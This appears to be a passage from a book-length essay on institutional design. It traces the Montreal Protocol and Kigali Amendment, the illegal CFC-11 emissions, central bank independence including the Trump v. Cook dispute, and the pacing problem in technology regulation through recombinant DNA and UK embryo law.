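The treaty first required richer countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1998. Chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under those limits, but they were mild enough that reluctant governments signed the treaty, and the parties soon replaced them.

| Year agreed | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
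| 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 |
| 1990 | None from 2000 |
| 1992 | None from 1996 |

Poorer countries had until 2010. In all cases the parties allowed small exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

Two features of the treaty made such quick revision possible. One is a set of standing expert panels, which report at least every four years on the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology. Engineers from companies that use the chemicals sit on the technology panel's committees and determine which substitutes work well enough for each use. Diplomats can therefore consult the people who will have to meet a deadline when they set it.

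The other is the adjustment procedure. Once a substance is on the treaty's list, a meeting of the parties can cut the permitted amount or bring the deadline forward. The parties try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new substance is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The adjustment procedure also eases Waring's population structure problem, because even with only one planet, the parties could learn from earlier versions of their own treaty.

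The treaty bans its parties from trading the listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. Parties also agreed to stop importing certain goods that contain the chemicals, such as fridges, from those countries. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that these restrictions changed the incentive to join. Staying out of a treaty is profitable when few countries belong, because factories can move to the countries outside it and supply everyone else. But once most countries belong and refuse to trade with the rest, an outsider loses both its suppliers and its customers. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it cut its use of the chemicals anyway to avoid the restrictions.

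Poorer countries objected that others had caused the damage and now wanted them to pay more for refrigeration. The treaty gives them ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person when they joined. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains this threshold. In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a fridge factory. Richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, once the money was available. But the extra time also allowed countries to expand their use of CFCs before the limits began to apply.

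Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year. A committee of ten parties looks into missed targets, and a country can report itself. The committee usually starts with a plan and an offer of help. If that fails, the parties can suspend the country's treaty rights, including its right to trade. These steps resemble the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in long-lived commons. In 1995, Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. They made aid conditional on a timetable and restricted Russian exports. Donors paid to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

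### An easy problem or a good design

Scholars disagree about how much of the treaty's success to credit to its design. Sunstein thinks it succeeded mainly because it was a very good bargain for the United States. The American government estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had followed. Barrett also stresses these figures, but he gives the trade restrictions and the payments to poorer countries much of the credit for getting the other countries to join.

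The industry was also unusually easy to regulate. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986. Early in March 1988 its chairman told senators that further cuts were unnecessary, but later that month, after an expert panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Critics have suspected that it expected to earn more from patented substitutes.

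Edward Parson, who published a history of the negotiations in 2003, argues instead that the 1987 targets created the market for CFC substitutes. Chemists already knew of compounds that might replace CFCs, but nobody was making them on a commercial scale, and they would cost more. DuPont had wound down its own search around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Companies had little reason to build plants for a more expensive product until governments restricted CFCs. Once the targets were in place, Parson argues, the technology panel helped companies find solutions faster than anyone had expected.

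Electronics manufacturers had thought the CFC they used to clean circuit boards would be among the hardest to replace. Within a few years, engineers from rival firms were sharing ways to clean the boards with water, or to solder them so they needed no cleaning. Across all uses, the chemical industry's new compounds replaced well under half of the CFCs. Companies eliminated the rest by plugging leaks, recycling, and switching to methods that needed neither.

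Charles Sabel and David Victor argued in 2022 that the parties didn't know in 1987 how to do what they had promised. In their view, the treaty worked because it made companies look for answers, pooled what they learned and revised the goals accordingly. A company that could show it had no alternative got an exemption, but only until the next review.

The two accounts are partly compatible. If people found a cheap solution only because the treaty's deadline forced them to look for it, that solution was a result of the treaty as well as a reason for its success. The favourable figures explain why Washington pushed for an agreement, but not why India joined. They also can't fully explain why the European Community resisted deep cuts until after 1987, since ultraviolet light is just as harmful to Europeans. With only one ozone treaty to study, nobody can say how it would have fared with weaker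 panels and no fund.

Sunstein's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the mismatch argument. The American estimate counted deaths up to the year 2165, so most of the people whose lives it valued had not been born. A government that served its own country's interests over nearly two centuries might be selfish towards foreigners, but it would hardly be short-sighted. Even so, the benefits were about 170 times the costs, so a government that gave the future much less weight could still have found the treaty worthwhile.

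### The contrast with Kyoto

In 1997 many of the same governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. It required richer countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and set no limits for poorer ones. It did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this penalty by not accepting a target for that period. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The United States never ratified the agreement.

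The United States Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The senators' evolved psychology can't have changed in nine years, so it can't by itself explain the difference. The costs of the treaties were very different, because CFCs were a small part of the economy while fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy. One estimate that Sunstein cites put the cost of the Kyoto Protocol to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion.

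A defender of the mismatch argument could answer that psychology explains why ozone loss and warming felt so different. Most people dread cancer, and a hole in the sky is easy to picture, but a slightly warmer world is neither frightening nor vivid. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have since used the same treaty against a gas whose main danger is warming, which provides a way to check this explanation.

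### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. On 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. HFCs were not on the treaty's list, so the parties had to amend it. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) cites the procedure they used, which is set out in the 1985 convention.

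Richer countries have to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most poorer countries, including China, have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut them by 85%. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by October 2026, and almost all had met their initial targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Without the amendment, HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050.

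The United States Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The danger was now a warmer climate, as with Kyoto, so dread of cancer can't explain the votes in favour. American companies made the replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the treaty, developing countries had accepted limits, and the cost was low. The Ozone Secretariat argues that limits on production suited HFCs better than the emission limits of the climate treaties because substitutes existed for many uses. These facts favour the incentive explanation, though cutting HFCs is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up coal and oil.

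The current worry is funding. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the technology panel estimated the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The total is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

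### Illegal CFC-11

The most serious known breach of the treaty involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Every country was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking it for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Air reaching Hawaii also carried CFC-11 along with other gases typical of eastern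 Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then questioned Chinese foam companies. Staff at 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used wind models and readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't locate the rest because no stations were well placed to do so.

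Chinese officials inspected foam companies and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to roughly their 2008–2012 average. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) wrote a full report on the episode for the treaty's scientific panel. China's record with other CFCs is better. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the decline as evidence that the phase-out of CFC-12 succeeded.

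Detection therefore took more than five years, and finding the source of the gas took another year. In the earlier model of two countries that can each cheat, with one round a year, a five-year lag raises the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.87. The comparison is loose, because the cheaters seem to have been private companies, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to stop them. Scientists found the breach by sampling the air. The treaty's own reporting had missed it because companies that break the law don't declare their output.

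Countries have been slow to fill gaps in the monitoring network. EIA International describes several years of talks and an assessment of ten possible sites for new stations. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on how host countries would run the new stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also faced another mismatch between reported and measured emissions, this time of HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases that the treaty controls. They responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the existing network is also shrinking.

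### When the ozone layer will recover

The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, after its executive summary (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

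A voter who judged the treaty by a single year's ozone hole could easily reach the wrong conclusion, because one year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak loss of ozone more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, and still expects recovery later this century. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000, the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

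The treaty is better judged against a world without it. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says the ozone layer would have almost disappeared by mid-century if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s.

One exemption has turned out badly. The parties did not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, because they expected only 0.5% to escape and thought such use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research showing that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. If these trends continue, they could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come around 2066 rather than WMO's date of 2040, so the researchers must be measuring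 recovery differently. The parties could close this gap in the treaty, but this time the experts' forecast was wrong for more than two decades before anyone corrected for it.

### Patience, impartiality and speed

Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so the treaty required governments to impose costs on companies and consumers for a recovery that many of the negotiators will not live to see. The rules have outlasted every government that signed them and have become stricter. This shows that people with our evolved minds can sustain a global agreement for a distant benefit.

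The treaty is a weaker test of impartiality. The United States expected to gain far more than it spent, and its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals also protected foreigners because everyone shares one atmosphere. The Multilateral Fund sent money abroad, but that money paid for cooperation the donors needed. Governments can evidently protect outsiders without caring much about them when doing so also serves their own interests. The treaty gives no reason to expect the same when a country would have to bear a heavy burden mainly for others.

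The ozone case is also consistent with the claim that evolved limits make governance slow and expensive. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and the first global limits, and another nine before richer countries had to stop using CFCs. It is hard to tell how much of this delay was due to impatience, because producers fought the theory and scientific estimates changed. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost. In 1984 its estimate was only 2% to 4%, which would have given even a patient government a reason to wait.

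The delay did less harm than it might have because CFCs hardly changed. Factories in 1987 made the same CFC-11 molecule as in the 1930s, so a limit that took two years to enter into force still applied to the right product, and a panel that reported every four years could keep up.

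## Central banks kept independent of elections

A government can sincerely promise low inflation and still have good reason to break the promise a year later. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to a central bank, the public body that issues the currency, and made it hard for ministers to overrule its decisions. Higher rates make loans more expensive immediately but usually take a year or more to slow inflation, so central banking regularly tests whether a democracy can accept a burden now for a benefit later.

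### Why governments break promises they meant

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. The government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once houses are standing, defending them is worth the money, and a government that cares about its citizens will do it. People expect this, so they build. This is called time inconsistency, because the government breaks its own plan even though its goals haven't changed. Unlike a person who discounts hyperbolically, it doesn't change how it weighs the present against the future.

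Patents solve a similar problem. Once someone has invented a drug, letting every factory copy it would be most efficient, but then few companies would pay to develop the next one. Legislators therefore fix the length of a patent in advance.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, apply the idea to inflation. In a simple version of their model, society's loss in a year is

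L = ½π² − b(π − πe),

where π is inflation in per cent, πe is the inflation that people expected, and b is the benefit of each point of surprise inflation. Surprises help because employers and workers agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheaper in real terms, so companies hire more people and output rises. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that one extra point was worth about $10 billion to the American government in 1981, when it owed about $1 trillion.

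Suppose b is 4 and the government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise, keeping it gives a loss of 0, but the government can do better by breaking it. Each extra point of inflation brings a benefit of 4 and a cost that rises with π, so the government gains by raising inflation until it reaches 4%. The loss is then ½ × 16 − 4 × 4 = −8, which is a gain.

People can do the same calculation. The government's best choice is 4% inflation whatever they expect, so they expect 4% and set wages to match. Because nobody is surprised, output doesn't rise, and society has a loss of 8 instead of 0.

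| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

The last row shows why the government can't solve the problem by simply delivering zero inflation. If wages have already risen by 4% but prices haven't, labour is too expensive and companies cut jobs.

Nobody in this model is irrational or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott write that the bad result "is not due to myopia", since the policymaker considers the effects of each decision on the whole future. In Barro and Gordon's model, the discount factor drops out of the calculation under discretion, so even a perfectly patient government ends up with 4% inflation. The result doesn't require rival groups either. Stokey (2003), in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even if all households are identical.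 A society with neither of the traits in the mismatch argument could therefore still have too much inflation.

Patience does matter once a government has a reputation to lose. Suppose people believe a promised rate, r, until the government breaks its word, and then expect 4% for a year before trusting it again. Breaking the promise gains ½(b − r)² now and costs ½(b² − r²) next year, which the government multiplies by its discount factor, δ. The lowest rate it can credibly promise is therefore

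r = b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

With b at 4, a government with a δ of 0.9 can keep inflation down to about 0.2%, while one with a δ of 0.6 can get it no lower than 1%. But a low δ may reflect elections rather than human nature. A perfectly patient finance minister who has a 60% chance of surviving in office until next year, and who wants good results only while in office, also has a δ of 0.6.

The model shows how high inflation could arise among sensible people, but not that it arose this way in the 1970s. Oil prices also jumped in that decade, and many economists misjudged how far unemployment could fall without raising inflation. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, objected that central bankers know that pushing unemployment too low causes inflation, so they don't try. A politician with an election in six months may be more tempted to do so.

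### Tying the government's hands

One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain from this. In the model above, a banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as society does chooses 1% inflation instead of 4%. People expect 1%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 0.5.

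A central banker who cared only about inflation would do even better in this simple model, but the model leaves out oil shocks. When a sudden rise in costs pushes up both prices and unemployment, such a banker would sacrifice too many jobs to fight inflation. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

The economist Lars Svensson proposed a way to avoid this cost in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The bank keeps society's priorities but receives an inflation target below the rate society wants. To deliver zero inflation in this example, the bank would need a target of −4%, which would look absurd. Real central banks mostly publish a target near 2% and intend to hit it. They can hit it if nobody expects them to raise output above a sustainable level, which amounts to making b zero.

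Appointing the right central banker achieves little if the government can dismiss them as soon as rates go up. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a plan difficult or impossible to abandon later, and central bank independence works as one only if the appointment is hard to undo. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can count on filling only two seats. A president can remove a governor only "for cause", and the Federal Reserve sets its own budget, so Congress can't threaten to cut its funding.

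A narrow mandate makes it easier to tell whether a central bank is doing its job. New Zealand's 1989 law made stable prices its central bank's main goal and required a published inflation target. The finance minister and the governor agreed on the target, which was initially 0–2%. Anyone could compare it with the official inflation figures, and the government could dismiss a governor who performed badly. The European Central Bank is harder to control because its mandate is in a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees.

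Independent central banks are evidence against the impossibility reading, since voters with ordinary minds have tolerated them for decades. They give less support to the design reading, because in Barro and Gordon's model without reputation, even perfectly patient and impartial people would need institutions with the same features. They also provide little evidence about in-group favouritism, because most of the benefits go to a country's own citizens.

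### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison in 1993. They scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, as the model predicts if people come to expect the inflation the government usually produces.

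Sixteen countries are a small sample, and later studies covered many more. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence, especially in the more democratic countries. But in 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan analyzed more than 100 countries, allowing the effect to differ between them, and found that independence significantly reduced inflation in only a minority.

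A president can ignore a law that grants the central bank independence. In 1992, Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often central bank governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation.

A more serious objection is that societies that hate inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, when their savings became worthless, and might have insisted on stable prices under any arrangement. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that opposition to inflation from banks and other financial firms produced both the low inflation and the independence. If so, a country without a similar lobby would gain little by copying Germany's central bank law.

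On 6 May 1997, five days after a general election, Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices soon fell by roughly half a percentage point. British attitudes to inflation can't have changed that quickly, so investors evidently expected the Bank's independence itself to lower inflation. However, some investors had probably feared higher inflation under Labour, so part of the fall may have been relief.

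Reforms elsewhere are harder to interpret. Davide Romelli counted 370 changes to central bank design in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023, and found that governments are more likely to strengthen independence after high inflation. Unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway, which can make a reform look more effective than it was. Romelli also found that countries copy their neighbours or reform to get a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and neither motive requires a public that especially hates inflation.

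Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2008 that independence should help most where politicians face moderate limits on their power. They reasoned that a law granting independence adds little where courts and parliament already restrain politicians, and that politicians will ignore it where nothing restrains them. Their comparison of reforms broadly fitted this pattern. Overall, the evidence suggests that independence lowers inflation in many countries, but by less than the contrast between Germany and Spain implies.

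Independence also doesn't prevent mistaken forecasts. In 2021 many central bankers expected the rise in inflation to fade without much action from them, but in 2022 inflation exceeded 9% in the United States and 10% in the euro area.

### What political pressure does

Formal independence doesn't stop politicians from pressuring central banks. Carola Binder reviewed country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards and found that about one in ten was under political pressure at any given time, nearly always to loosen policy. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. This doesn't establish which came first, since high inflation might also lead presidents to quarrel with central bankers.

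Thomas Drechsel tried to isolate the effect of political pressure on the Fed, using records of contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. His method relies on Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to ease monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 7% over the following decade with no lasting gain in output. This matches the model's prediction, but the estimate relies on a single president's behaviour, and oil prices and wage controls also affected inflation in those years.

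Turkey is a more extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in the last four months of 2021, although inflation was rising. By October 2022 annual inflation had reached about 85%. Energy was expensive everywhere that year, but inflation in the euro area peaked at less than 11%. Turkey's rate cuts were partly due to Erdoğan's mistaken belief about interest rates, which neither impatience nor a broken promise explains.

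### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

President Donald Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates. On 25 August he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denies the allegation and sued, and in September a federal judge allowed her to stay in office while the case continued.

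On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to suspend that order. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that courts can review such a removal and that the protection from removal is constitutional. The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump hadn't given Cook proper notice or a chance to answer the charge. They set a "substantial threshold" for cause but didn't fully define it or decide whether the allegation against Cook would meet it.

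Roberts's reasoning resembles the economists'. The opinion describes how Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and then decided to restrain itself by placing the power to print money elsewhere. It also quotes Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1790, long before anyone had a model of time inconsistency. He wanted a national bank under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

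The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices ruled that presidents may fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception for now. The exception may not be secure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority for Cook but had earlier doubted that the Fed could be treated differently, writing that its independence had the same constitutional basis as other agencies', according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025). Congress could also repeal the protection, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

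Trump tried again in October 2026, when he set up a committee to investigate Cook (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). Its three members are his top economic adviser and two other people he chose for senior posts. On 17 November Cook's lawyer released a letter refusing to take part and calling the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)). Both sides have asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, and Cook remains in office.

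So far the pressure hasn't produced the policy Trump wanted. On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years. The vote was unanimous and included the new chair, Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). Trump called the decision "a raise against Trump", although inflation had been above target for five years (Pringle, 2026, *It's a raise against Trump*). We can't tell from one vote whether the Fed would have acted sooner without the threats, but it does show that an official can disappoint the president who appointed him. Long terms and protection from removal are meant to allow this.

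### Who gave them the right?

Americans have abolished an independent central bank before. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, accusing it of making the rich richer at the expense of farmers and labourers. He easily won re-election, and the country went without a central bank for almost 80 years. The Supreme Court wrote in its opinion that his campaign caused much of the financial turmoil that followed. But Jackson's complaint was reasonable for a believer in democracy, since private shareholders chose 20 of the bank's 25 directors.

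Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives the modern version of the democratic objection to independent central banks in *Unelected Power* (2018). Voters can't remove central bankers, whose decisions can cause people to lose their jobs or homes. Central bankers' power has also grown. After the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, the Fed bought so many bonds that its assets rose from about $0.9 trillion to nearly $9 trillion. These purchases supported employment, but they also raised share and house prices, which benefited people who already owned these assets.

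Defenders reply that elected legislators created these banks, set their goals and can change the law. A parliament that chooses the inflation target and leaves only the interest rate to experts keeps the more political decision. They also argue that delegation gives voters what they want. In the model, the same citizens have a loss of 0 with a binding promise and 8 without one, so they are worse off when the government keeps its freedom to act.

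That argument is weaker when citizens disagree. In the model, all citizens have the same interests, but someone with a large mortgage and an insecure job may reasonably accept more inflation than a pensioner with savings. An independent bank can then settle a political dispute in one side's favour while appearing only to keep a promise. The power to repeal the law does not fully answer this objection, because independence works only if repeal is difficult.

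Tucker would still allow independence, but only where legislators can state a clear goal, the public broadly agrees on it, and politicians would otherwise struggle to keep their word. Experts must also have tools they can reasonably expect to work, and must not make major choices about who gains and who loses. Setting interest rates to meet a published inflation target comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It is less clear that buying trillions of dollars of bonds meets them, or that an independent AI regulator would where people still disagree about what it should achieve.

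## Can law keep up with fast technology?

A central bank can raise interest rates on the day its committee votes because legislators set its goal years earlier. But most rules about technology require a new or amended law, and the technology may have changed by the time it passes. This pacing problem could explain weak governance even if nobody were short-sighted or biased towards their own group.

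### Why speed would hamper unbiased lawmakers

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called such delays "cultural lag". His main example was industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were rare, and it made sense for an injured worker to sue whoever was at fault. Machines made injuries common, but American states kept the old rule for decades before they passed laws that compensated workers almost automatically. Ogburn also thought the United States had started conserving its forests at least 25 years too late. He admitted that these lags are hard to measure because someone has to judge when the policy should have changed.

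Ogburn also considered the mismatch argument. According to *Social Change*, a 1924 review of his book, he asks in the last part whether culture has changed so fast that it conflicts with people's unchanging biological nature. But cultural lag doesn't depend on the answer.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology, described this lag as a dilemma in 1980. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that it is extremely hard to control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the passage.

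Suppose a regulator cares about future harms as much as present ones and has to decide whether to ban a technology with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. A ban today would lose 20 units of benefits, more than the expected harm of 10, so the regulator allows the technology. Five years later it turns out to be harmful, but so many businesses rely on it that removing it would cause a loss of 120, so the regulator leaves it alone. Both decisions were sensible, yet society suffers 100 units of harm that an early ban would have prevented at a loss of 20.

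*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a less drastic policy, in which a regulator caps how far a company scales up a technology and changes the cap as evidence arrives. This can work because people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, as well as by using it more widely. If a cap in the example causes a loss of 3 units by delaying benefits but keeps the later loss from removal down to 40, the expected loss is 3 + 0.1 × 40, or 7, which is lower than with either the ban or no action. Several leaders of AI companies now propose slowing their own technology, but a cap works only if the regulator can revise it in time.

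The American legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote about the pacing problem in 2011, argued that legislators often write laws as if the world will stand still. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the ban until 1996. Marchant also thought that legal procedures were getting slower, partly because American agencies must do more and more analysis before they issue a rule. In 2001, judges in a competition case against Microsoft complained that they were assessing conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

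Broad wording helps laws keep up with new technology, but only up to a point. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act to fit any technology, but home video recorders and streaming still caused disputes that nobody had foreseen. Lawmakers then have to choose between acting without enough facts and doing nothing.

The size of the problem depends on how fast the technology changes. If a capability doubles every year, a law that takes five years to write and enforce will apply to systems 32 times as capable as the ones its drafters studied. If it doubles every six months, they will be 1,024 times as capable. But the food additive ban shows that a long delay needn't be due to fast-changing technology, since people had decades to see that the ban was out of date.

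### How long earlier rules took

Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, developed quickly but did not wait long for rules. This suggests that speed is not the main obstacle to governing technology. In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a new enzyme made it easy to join almost any two pieces of DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

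In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a disorderly meeting with a final vote just before lunch on the last day, when only four or five people opposed the provisional safety rules. A committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the rules the next day for laboratories with federal funding, about 20 months after the first alarm. Full NIH guidelines, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces to the meeting, followed in 1976.

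*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why research of this kind is easier to control than a product already on sale. Public agencies fund much of it and can attach conditions to the money, and the researchers form a small network of experts who know one another. Self-interest also helped at Asilomar. On the last evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree.

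The quick agreement had drawbacks. A campaign group, Science for the People, objected that scientists were deciding without the public, and towns and legislators fought over the research for years. The rules were also probably stricter than necessary. By 1977 experts had largely dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ, but the NIH didn't substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

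Britain took much longer to regulate embryo research. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in July 1978. The government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. Two years later, the inquiry recommended a licensing authority and a ban on growing embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament turned these proposals into law in 1990, and the authority began work in 1991.

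Much of that delay came from moral disagreement, and the delay changed the result. In 1985 members of parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Over the next few years, doctors and scientists ran a voluntary licensing scheme and made their case to the public. In 1990 members voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

The 14-day limit was ahead of the technology, since scientists didn't manage to keep human embryos alive for 13 days until 2016. But the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that it therefore didn't cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later. A legislature can evidently move fast when nearly everyone agrees and the change is simple.

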